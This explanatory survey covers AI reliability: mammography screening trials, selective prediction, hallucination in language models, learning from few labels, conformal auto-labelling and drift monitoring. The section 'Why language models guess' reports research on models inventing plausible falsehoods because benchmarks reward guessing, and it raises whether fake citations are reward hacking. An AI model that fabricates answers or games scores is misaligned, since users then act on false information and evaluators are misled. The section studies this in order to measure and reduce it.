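In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, tested whether AI could direct that effort better. It randomly assigned women to the usual double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score and the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

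Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and the AI group did not have more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI.

This is strong evidence for the whole arrangement, because the women were assigned at random and the researchers waited to see which cancers screening had missed. It is much weaker evidence about uncertainty, because the score ranks women by their risk of cancer and not by how doubtful the prediction is. An obvious tumour gets a high score but leaves little doubt. The software also never worked alone, so the trial did not test whether it could detect its own errors. Finally, the result cannot separate the benefit of sending some images to a second reader from the benefit of showing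 radiologists where to look.

In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, Verboom and colleagues (2025) used about 41,500 past examinations from the Dutch screening programme to study a model that estimates both the chance of cancer and its own uncertainty. If the estimated uncertainty was low, the model's output determined whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, the decision of the two radiologists counted.

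| | Two radiologists | AI when certain, otherwise radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 62% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The model's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations where it was certain and 0.87 on the rest. Its uncertainty therefore picked out the examinations on which it did worse, which is what selective prediction needs.

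However, the study used past decisions, so the model didn't affect anyone's care. Radiologists might read differently if they saw only the 62% of examinations on which the model was uncertain, and women might object to a recall that no doctor had approved. All the examinations came from one country's programme, so the results don't show whether the model would still be uncertain about the right images on a new type of scanner. A hospital would want a trial like the Swedish one before letting any software read examinations alone.

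### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but it often makes up a plausible falsehood instead, which researchers call a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason hallucinations arise and another reason they persist.

Hallucinations arise in pretraining, when a language model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This prediction draws on Alan Turing's result that the share of items appearing only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear once, many others probably never appear,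 and a model that imitates the text will invent dates for those people. This happens even if the training text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so they favour guessing, as the training rewards in the previous section do. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer with made-up details. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so they favour the versions that guess.

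OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| "I don't know" | 52% | 1% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if each error costs one point | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on the usual measure, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. With a penalty of one point per error, the other model is far ahead, but a program that always answered "I don't know" would score zero and beat both.

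The proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the penalty for an error should be t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points for t = 75%. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is then p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero exactly when p is above 75%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions had told it to abstain when its confidence was below 75%.

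The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this cut errors but lowered accuracy for the four models, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would not adopt it. With the penalty stated in the question, the same method improved every model's score. This supports the claim about incentives, but nobody has tested whether new scoring rules would change how companies train their models.

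*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this explanation. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because it only computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to produce some. This objection doesn't explain the SimpleQA results, because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and one of OpenAI's models produced it, or something like it, for half of the questions. The paper is more convincing when it doubts that a model always has a usable signal of whether it can answer correctly, since scoring can't reward a model for acting on a signal it lacks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models do have such signals and are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

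The same paper describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model hallucinates on some inputs. Their definition counts any output that differs from the correct one as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program with a database of known questions and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims hold because they use different definitions of hallucination. No system can answer every question correctly, but a system can avoid false answers if its users let it decline often enough.

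A model may invent an answer because it can't recall the fact or because its training rewarded answering over abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them in an experiment. It proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The distinction matters for choosing a fix, because a search tool can supply a missing fact but won't stop a model from guessing when the search finds nothing.

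## How much can be learned from few labelled examples?

A few dozen labels per category are often enough if a pretrained model already separates the categories well, but often too few otherwise. Most methods that need fewer labels rely on an assumption instead, and checking that assumption usually requires some labels.

At a hospital where 2% of patients are ill, finding 50 ill patients by random sampling takes about 2,500 labels. At five minutes per label, a specialist would need 208 hours, or more than five working weeks. The hospital could instead label only patients who trigger the alarm from the first section. At that prevalence, about 17% of these patients are ill, so about 295 labels would yield 50 cases. But the alarm misses 40% of ill patients, and the 50 cases would include none of those. A model trained on them would mostly learn to find patients the alarm already catches.

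### Pretraining, and the case of satellite maps

Pretraining moves most of the learning to data without labels. For example, developers hide part of each image and train a network to fill it in. The network learns to turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar inputs getting similar numbers. Developers then fit a small classifier to the embeddings of their few labelled cases, or fine-tune the network itself. This works if the embedding preserves the differences that matter for the task.

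Classifiers built on pretrained embeddings don't always work well with few labels. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, fitted simple classifiers to embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. These classifiers correctly labelled 85.0% of the everyday photographs in CIFAR-10, but only 35.9% of photographs of the retina, where they had 80 labelled examples for each of five grades of disease.

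Satellite mapping needs methods that learn from few labels more than most fields do, because satellites photograph the same farmland every few days, but somebody usually has to go there to find out what is growing. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEarth Foundations*, describe a Google DeepMind model that summarises a year of observations, including optical images, radar images and climate records, in 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land. They trained it on more than 3 billion observations. Google publishes these numbers, called embeddings, so a user needs only some labels and a simple classifier.

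Brown and colleagues tested the embeddings on 15 mapping tasks, comparing AlphaEarth with the best other method for each one.

| Labels per category | Average cut in error against the next-best method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 10.4% |
| All available for training (49 to 300) | 23.9% |

The method is meant to reduce the need for labels, but its advantage was smallest where labels were scarcest. This is likely because results with one example per category depend heavily on whether that example is typical, and a better embedding can't make up for an atypical one. The reductions in error are also relative, so a 10.4% reduction would lower an error rate of 30% to about 27%.

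AlphaEarth no longer leads on these tests. Ai2 released OlmoEarth v1.3 on 22 October 2026, also with ready-made embeddings for the whole planet. The technical report, *OlmoEarth v1.3* (2026), gives results on eight of AlphaEarth's own datasets. OlmoEarth's 128-number embeddings beat both AlphaEarth and a third model, TESSERA v2, on seven of them. TESSERA v2 did better than OlmoEarth on the eighth, crop types in Ethiopia, which had been the one classification task on which AlphaEarth had no clear lead over its rivals.

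Small farms seem to be hard for AlphaEarth in general. In *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (2026), AlphaEarth matched TESSERA at classifying land cover but was much worse than every other approach at telling crops apart.

In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) transferred crop classifiers between five US counties and small farms in India. On US counties held out of training, classifiers using AlphaEarth embeddings reached an average F1 score of 0.82, while those using small sets of hand-designed measures, such as how green a field gets and when, reached 0.37 to 0.45. The order reversed when classifiers were transferred between continents without local labels. Those using the embeddings kept 16–28% of the accuracy they had in the region where they were trained, while those using two of the hand-designed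 sets kept 60–93%.

Fifty labelled fields per crop from the new region helped more than anything from the old region. Training on those fields alone gave an F1 score of 0.64 when one continent was the new region and 0.97 when the other was. Adding the labelled fields from the old region lowered the scores to 0.50 and 0.92.

The experimental set-up probably explains part of the embeddings' poor transfer in India. Goyal and colleagues pooled each Indian embedding over a square of 2.56 hectares, but the average field covered only a quarter of a hectare, so most of the pooled area was neighbouring land. Each embedding also describes a calendar year, so the one for 2021 missed the first half of the growing season for a crop that farmers had sown in late 2020. Pooling over the field alone might give much better transfer.

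Labels transfer better between years than between continents. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) reports that a classifier fitted to AlphaEarth embeddings for 2023 in Maine worked for every year from 2018 to 2023 with little loss in performance. A mapping agency there could pay for one year of labels and reuse them for other years.

### Training on the model's own guesses

Semi-supervised learning uses unlabelled cases from the task itself. FixMatch, a well-known method for images, combines ordinary training on the labelled images with the following steps:

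1. Make a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, for example by flipping it, and let the network classify the copy.
2. If the network's top answer has a probability above a fixed threshold, such as 95%, treat that answer as the label. Otherwise skip the image for now.
3. Alter the same image heavily and train the network to give the same answer for it.

The method assumes that confident guesses are mostly right.

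Researchers designed FixMatch and its relatives for networks that start from nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked whether they still help when the network is already pretrained. They used six datasets with between 1 and 80 labels per category, and started from either CLIP or DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without captions. They kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained a small add-on. These are average accuracies with one kind of add-on, called LoRA:

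| Method | Starting from CLIP | Starting from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| SoftMatch (trusts guesses by degrees) | 59.7% | 50.2% |
| Retraining on one model's guesses | 54.7% | 52.9% |
| Retraining on the votes of four models | 60.5% | 61.2% |

On average, FixMatch did worse than training on the labels alone, despite using thousands of extra unlabelled images. But the averages combine very different results. On aerial scenes with two labels per category, SoftMatch raised CLIP's accuracy from 72.1% to 83.7%. On judging distance in driving scenes, it lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 71.7% to 27.9%, close to random guessing among the four categories.

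Earlier papers may have reported larger gains because researchers tuned the methods with labels that a real user wouldn't have. A method that needs only 40 labels saves little labelling if its inventors used thousands more to choose its settings. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by ranking settings on seven statistics computed from unlabelled images. Their choice came within 2.6 points of the best possible settings on average, while settings picked at random were off by 8.9 points. That six-point difference is larger than SoftMatch's four-point gain with CLIP over using labels alone, so tuning with extra labels could easily account for a gain of that size.

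As in the DomainBed tests, the gain also depends on the baseline, and it is smaller when the ordinary model is well tuned. Zhang and colleagues note that Oliver and colleagues made similar observations in 2018, before these pretrained networks existed.

Zhang and colleagues blame poor guesses at the labels rather than the unlabelled data themselves. Their remedy, shown in the last row of the table, was to fine-tune CLIP and DINOv2 in two ways each, let the four resulting models vote on every unlabelled image, and train a final model on the votes. This gave the best average with either network. But the final model benefits from two pretrained networks, while the labels-only model benefits from just one. A vote among four labels-only models would be a fairer baseline, and the main comparison doesn't include it. Retraining on a single model's guesses had effects ranging from a three-point drop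 in the average to a one-point gain, depending on the network and the add-on, so the variety of models seems to matter more than the unlabelled images do.

In all these tests, the unlabelled images came from the same dataset as the labelled ones. A hospital's archive is messier. Suppose developers want to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs, and the archive also has scans of collapsed lungs. The network can only answer "pneumonia" or "healthy", and it may well give one of those answers with 99% confidence. Step 2 then accepts the wrong label, and step 3 reinforces it. A higher threshold won't help much. Developers can screen out unusual images first, although no detector catches them all, or they can have an expert check a random sample of the accepted labels. As with the Indian fields, data from elsewhere can do harm even when the labels are correct.

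### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, developers spend the labelling budget on the cases that should improve the model most. They train a model on a small labelled batch and run it on the remaining cases. An expert labels the cases with the least certain predictions, and the developers retrain the model and repeat. This assumes that uncertain cases are informative, which is only partly true. A blurred scan may get a 50/50 prediction because nobody could read it, and trying to label it would waste the expert's time. The saving is also hard to predict. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which language models halved the manual effort, and other work suggesting that a badly chosen set-up can do worse than labelling cases at random.

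Large language models can now do many text tasks with no training examples, so one might think active learning is obsolete. Romberg and colleagues surveyed 144 language researchers and practitioners between December 2024 and January 2025, and most of them disagreed. These answers come from the 138 who had at some point struggled with a lack of labelled data:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Labelled data remain a limiting factor | 94% |
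| They limit work on problems of a certain complexity | 91% |
| Many problems will still need supervised learning | 80% |
| They limit work in certain languages | 75% |
| Training data written by generative AI are a viable solution for my tasks | 30% |

In a survey by Romberg and colleagues, 63 respondents had used active learning, and over half of those who hadn't would consider it. In a similar survey from 2009, 20% had used it, but the two samples aren't comparable. Romberg and colleagues had emailed 601 people who had published on active learning and are unlikely to call it obsolete. Language models have also improved a great deal since January 2025.

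The more informative answers are about 33 recent projects in which people did the labelling. Respondents called 91% of these projects successful but said active learning was effective in only 67%, so some projects succeeded without much help from it. Most projects used small language models such as BERT, and only two used a model with a billion parameters or more. Labelling most often stopped when the budget ran out (39%).

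The obstacles to active learning are mostly practical. Among people who had never tried it, 49% said they lacked the expertise and 37% thought it would take too much work to set up. Only 14% doubted that it works. Several respondents expect language models to do part of the labelling and people the rest, so the two approaches may well merge.

### Combining rough rules

Weak supervision replaces expert labels with labels from several cheap, unreliable sources. To find urgent emails, a developer might write one rule that looks for "as soon as possible", another that checks whether the sender is a manager, and a third that counts exclamation marks. A program combines the rules' outputs into a label for each email, and the developer trains a model on those labels.

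Suppose three such rules are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. The developer can even estimate the 80% without a single label. Two rules with accuracy a agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If two equally accurate rules make errors independently, do better than guessing and agree on 68% of emails, each must have an accuracy of 0.80. With three rules of different accuracy, the agreement rates between each pair are enough to work out each rule's accuracy.

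All of this assumes that the rules make independent mistakes. If two of them are the same rule in different words, they outvote the third whenever it disagrees, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Because those two always agree, they would also look far more accurate than they are.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) measured how many expert labels could be saved by combining imperfect labellers, in this case two language models instead of rules. The task was to label news articles as left, centre or right, with at most 5% of the final labels wrong. Experts labelled the articles on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. A program that chose which model to trust for each article, and how much, saved 42%. Unlike pure weak supervision, this program needed articles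 with expert labels to learn from.

### Tables and TabPFN

Hospital records and loan applications are mostly tables, and the columns mean different things in each one. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, deals with this variation by pretraining on invented tables. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that, during training, a program repeatedly draws a random mechanism for how some columns influence others, generates a table from it, and holds back outcomes for the network to predict. After enough of these tables, the network can predict outcomes in real ones. The user supplies labelled rows and new rows together, and the network predicts the new outcomes in one pass, without further training.

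In theory, the training pushes the network's predictions towards

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, φ) · P(φ | D) dφ

where D is the user's labelled rows and φ stands for a possible mechanism. That is, it averages over all the mechanisms in the program's repertoire, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows. With few rows, many mechanisms still fit, and the repertoire has a large influence on the answer. TabPFN therefore assumes that real tables resemble the invented ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a variant, Real-TabPFN, that went on to train on real tables as well.

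The first version of TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives limits of a million rows and 6,000 columns for the version released on 14 September 2026. The TabPFN-3.5 family ranked first among 89 methods on TabArena, the standard benchmark. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests on later periods and on new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training data. Carefully tuned ordinary neural networks were still ahead on both kinds of test and on large tables, but TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on both kinds of test when tables had up to 100,000 rows.

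Those ranks don't measure how many labels TabPFN saves, and results on medical tables are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. TabPFN-3 scored higher on the Diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) and the Heart dataset (0.901 against 0.885), but these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. It scored clearly lower on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). TabPFN is an easy first method to try on a small table, but a hospital should still compare it with a tuned alternative.

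### Asking a large model for the labels

Prompting needs the fewest labels. The user describes the task, perhaps adds a handful of worked examples, and the model answers without any change to its weights. Most of the agent-building teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed work this way. Prompting relies on the model having learned the task in pretraining and on the user being able to explain in words what each category means.

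Some developers use the answers directly. Others use the large model as a labeller and train a smaller, cheaper model on its output. Either way, they need to know how often it is wrong, and this varies a lot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, cite accuracies from 48% to 94% that Microsoft reported for its own labelling service. Candès and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on three tasks:

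| Task | GPT-4o's labels that were wrong | Expert labels saved with at most 5% wrong overall |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaning of an article | 37.7% | 13.8% |
| Whether a headline treats global warming as serious | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Whether a text is misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% |

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but some expert labels are still needed to measure how many they make on a given task. GPT-4o was more accurate on misinformation than on global warming, yet it saved fewer expert labels on misinformation. The saving depends on how well the model's stated confidence separates its correct labels from its wrong ones. A fixed rule that accepted every label with a stated confidence above 90% left 10.1% of the global-warming labels wrong, twice the limit.

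The harm that wrong labels do to a model trained on them depends on the kind of mistake. Go back to the illness that affects 2% of patients, and suppose a machine labels 10,000 records and is right 95% of the time for ill and well patients alike. It correctly labels 190 of the 200 ill patients, but it also labels 490 well ones as ill. So 72% of the "ill" labels are wrong, from a labeller with 95% accuracy. If the mistakes are random, a model trained on enough of these labels will learn

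P(labelled ill | x) = 0.05 + 0.90 · P(ill | x)

The predicted risk rises with the true risk, so the model still ranks patients correctly. But its probabilities are wrong, and it predicts a risk of 6.8% for a patient whose true risk is 2%.

Machine labellers seldom make random mistakes. If a labeller marks every patient whose record mentions antibiotics as ill, a model trained on its labels will learn to do the same, and more labels from that labeller won't correct it. The model will also score highly on a test set labelled the same way, because the score measures agreement with the labeller.

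In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) show how such mistakes distort research. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Judged against the conclusions from human labels, about 31% were wrong even with the best models, and half were wrong with small models. Rewording the prompt explained very little of the difference, so better instructions are unlikely to be enough.

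Baumann and colleagues found that using only 100 human labels kept false discoveries to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a correction. But a small sample misses many real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels about 20% of the conclusions were wrong. Statistical corrections for machine labels also reduced false discoveries, but in some cases they raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. The study used the labels in regressions and did not train classifiers on them, but the same concern applies to classifiers because they also estimate how labels relate to inputs.

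### Accepting machine labels under a stated error rate

Huang and colleagues propose a method, Conformal Labeling, that keeps only part of the machine's labels and limits the average share of mistakes among them. It uses the same kind of reasoning as the prediction sets in the previous section. The user picks a limit α, say 10%, and then:

1. Experts label a random sample of n cases from the pile. The machine labels everything and gives each label an uncertainty score.
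2. The user counts the machine's mistakes in the sample, n₀. The estimated share of wrong labels in the whole pile is (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1).
3. For each of the m remaining machine labels, the user works out p, roughly the share of the known mistakes that had a lower uncertainty score. A small p means that the machine was seldom this sure when it was wrong.
4. The user sorts the labels by p and accepts the first j of them, with j as large as possible while

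m · (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) · p / j ≤ α

where p belongs to the last label accepted. The top of the fraction estimates how many wrong labels get through.

Suppose experts check 999 cases and find 199 mistakes, so about 20% of the machine's labels are wrong. Among 10,000 labels, about 2,000 would be wrong, and about 600 of those would pass a cut-off of p = 0.30. If 6,000 labels pass in total, about a tenth of them are wrong, and the user can accept all 6,000.

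In tests with 1,000 expert labels and a limit of 10%, the method kept the error at or just below 10% and accepted very different shares of the labels:

| Task and model | Wrong before selection | Labels accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 38.3% | 9.9% |
| Medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B | 28.9% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| General knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 80.1% | 10.0% |

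Experts or a better model have to label the rest. Candès and colleagues instead limit the error rate across the whole finished dataset, including the expert labels, so their 5% limit allows a higher error rate among the machine's labels.

Like the guarantees for prediction sets, this one requires old and new cases to come from the same distribution. This is easier to ensure here than in deployment, because the user can draw the expert sample at random from the pile. The assumption fails if someone reuses last year's sample for this year's records. Huang and colleagues report that the method still worked under moderate shift in their experiments, but the proof doesn't cover shift. The limit also applies only to the average, so a single batch can exceed it.

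When an outcome is rare, most of the labels for it can be wrong even if the overall error rate is low. The machine in the example with 10,000 records is wrong on only 5% of them, so with a 10% limit on errors the method would tend to accept every label, including the "ill" ones, 72% of which are wrong. Huang and colleagues describe an extension that controls the error rate separately in each group, and a hospital could treat the records labelled "ill" as one group. But if experts labelled 1,000 records at random, only about 68 would be in that group. To get 1,000 in the group, experts would have to label nearly 15,000 records at random, or check only records that the machine labels "ill".

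## How can failure be noticed when true outcomes come late or never?

The most dependable way to notice failure is to label a small random sample of recent cases and count the errors. Checks that use no labels are faster and take less work, but they flag harmless changes and miss some harmful ones. Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases can give a somewhat more precise estimate of the error rate for the same labelling work.

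### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Nobody can compute a model's accuracy until the true outcomes arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes typical delays. A bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer reports it, a subscription service counts a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. The first outcomes to arrive may also be unrepresentative. Borrowers who default within three months probably differ from those who default after two years, so an early accuracy estimate can mislead even if every label is correct.

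Acting on a prediction can change the outcome or hide it. Suppose an alarm sounds for 100 patients, 40 of whom would be transferred to intensive care without intervention. Nurses respond to every alarm and prevent half of these transfers. The records then show 20 transfers, so the alarm's PPV appears to be 20% when it was really 40%, and it would appear even lower if the nurses prevented more. Sepsis alarms can instead look more accurate than they are, because an alarm may prompt the orders that define a sepsis case. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never find out whether it was fraud.

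Before launch, a hospital can run a model without showing staff its alarms, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did, and record outcomes that the alarms haven't influenced. That doesn't help once staff respond to the alarms. The bank can let a small random share of suspicious payments through and see which turn out to be fraudulent. A hospital can't easily withhold warnings about sick patients at random, so its best option may be to have specialists review a sample of charts and judge whether each alarm was justified.

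### What a check costs

If a model is right 90% of the time, 100 randomly chosen labels are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 6 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 1,000 labels to within about 2.

A hospital needs about 320 labels to have an 80% chance of noticing that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%. If each label takes five minutes, a specialist spends nearly 27 hours on every check. Frequent checks also produce false alarms, two or three a year for a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate.

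### Comparing new data with old

Because labels are expensive, many monitoring tools look for changes in the data instead. A drift test compares recent inputs, or the model's recent outputs, with old ones. One common version works like this:

1. Take a sample of old cases and a recent batch, such as the last two weeks.
2. Measure how far apart they are. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a similarity score k for pairs of cases:

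MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)

3. Pool all the cases, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the MMD again. Repeat this several hundred times to see how large it gets by chance.
4. Raise an alarm if the real value is larger than 95% of the random ones.

If the old and new cases come from the same distribution, new cases are as similar to old cases as they are to each other, and the MMD is close to zero.

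Like the detectors of unfamiliar inputs described earlier, a drift test misses a pure concept shift, in which the inputs and the model's outputs stay the same. It also raises alarms over harmless changes. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested two models for tables, TabPFN and the similar TabICL, under 14 kinds of shift. They counted a shift as harmless if accuracy fell by no more than 4.8 points. The MMD test raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless shifts.

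Their own method, CALD, tries to detect only harmful shifts. It briefly retrains the last part of the model with two aims, to contradict its original predictions on the new batch and to stay correct on some labelled old cases. If the new batch resembles the old data, these aims conflict, and the model does badly on the labelled cases. If the batch is different enough, the model can achieve both. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the model does unusually well on the labelled cases, compared with a record of earlier runs on ordinary batches. These are the results for six of the 14 shifts, with CALD running on TabICL:

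| Data | Change in accuracy (points) | MMD test: share of batches with an alarm | CALD: share of batches with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | −8.9 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | −12.4 | 68% | 99% |
| UCI Heart Disease | −15.6 | 100% | 71% |

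In the first row, the MMD test always raised an alarm about a shift that made the model more accurate. CALD did better there but still raised an alarm for every Bank Marketing batch. Whether that was a mistake depends on the user, since some hospitals would want to know about a loss of 4.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours CALD because the researchers chose one of its settings using data they knew had shifted. They report that a fixed setting performed about as well on average.

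Nguyen and colleagues also explain why no monitor of this kind can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. When only the inputs change, accuracy falls only if the kinds of cases the model gets wrong become more common. But the monitor reacts to any large change in the mix of cases, including a change among cases the model handles well.

### The Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested drift detection on the records of 143,049 patients from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. It used 91 inputs, and testing each one separately at the 5% level would give four or five false alarms per batch on average. The researchers instead ran a single MMD test on the model's outputs, because this combination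 worked best on artificial changes such as added noise. They tracked changes over time with a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

The detector found shifts between older and younger patients, and for patients from nursing homes. It also found one when the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction. At one hospital, it found changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). These changes mattered, since AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

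It raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. That was a miss only if the switch made the predictions worse. It also found no shift between the pandemic as a whole and earlier years, although the 14-day window did show one in April 2020, during the first wave. Averaging over a long period can hide a short emergency, while a short window has fewer cases and so misses smaller changes.

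Some shifts are easier to foresee than to detect. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied twelve years of records from a Boston hospital and trained a separate model on each year's data to predict deaths. The years fell into two groups, before and after the hospital changed its diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10, and the models' performance split in roughly the same way. They present their method as an early warning, but the evidence comes largely from one event, whose date the hospital knew in advance. A list of planned changes to codes, equipment and laboratory tests would have given the same warning without any analysis of the data.

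### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself. The simplest is to average the model's stated confidence, which gives too high a figure if the model is overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a confidence threshold instead:

1. Measure accuracy on labelled old cases. Suppose it is 90%.
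2. Find the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, say 0.70.
3. Count how many of the new, unlabelled cases fall below 0.70. If 18% do, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

This assumes that the share of cases below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift. This assumption fails if the model becomes confidently wrong.

A second method trains the same network twice with different random seeds and uses how often the two disagree as an estimate of the error rate. Like a deep ensemble, it relies on the networks making different mistakes. If both have learned the same shortcut, the estimated error will be too low.

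Garg and colleagues compared these estimates with the true accuracy. The table shows how far off each was on average, in percentage points:

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Man-made objects, subtypes absent from training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

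The threshold method was the best of the three on all four, but a hospital can't rely on an estimate that is off by 18 points when deciding whether to keep using a model. The error was largest where the new data included kinds of object absent from the training data, so a good record on milder shifts is weak evidence that the method will work on severe ones.

*ODP-Bench* tested ten methods on 29 datasets to see how well each could rank a set of models by their accuracy on new data. On artificially damaged photographs from CIFAR-10, the agreement method's ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ranking. On Camelyon17, the tumour images from a new hospital, the correlation was −0.64, so someone using the method to choose a model would have tended to pick a bad one. The threshold method's correlation on Camelyon17 was 0.30.

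No method can work for every shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different error rates. In the clinic example from the first section, suppose 20% of patients have flu, and 80% of those with flu cough, as do 10% of the rest. A model that diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs is wrong for 12% of patients. Later, the share who cough rises from 24% to 66%. If this is because flu has become more common (label shift), 80% of patients now have it, and the model is wrong for 18% of them. If more patients cough but the risk of flu is unchanged both for those who cough and for those who don't (covariate shift), the model is wrong for 24%. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine P(Y|X) in the new data.

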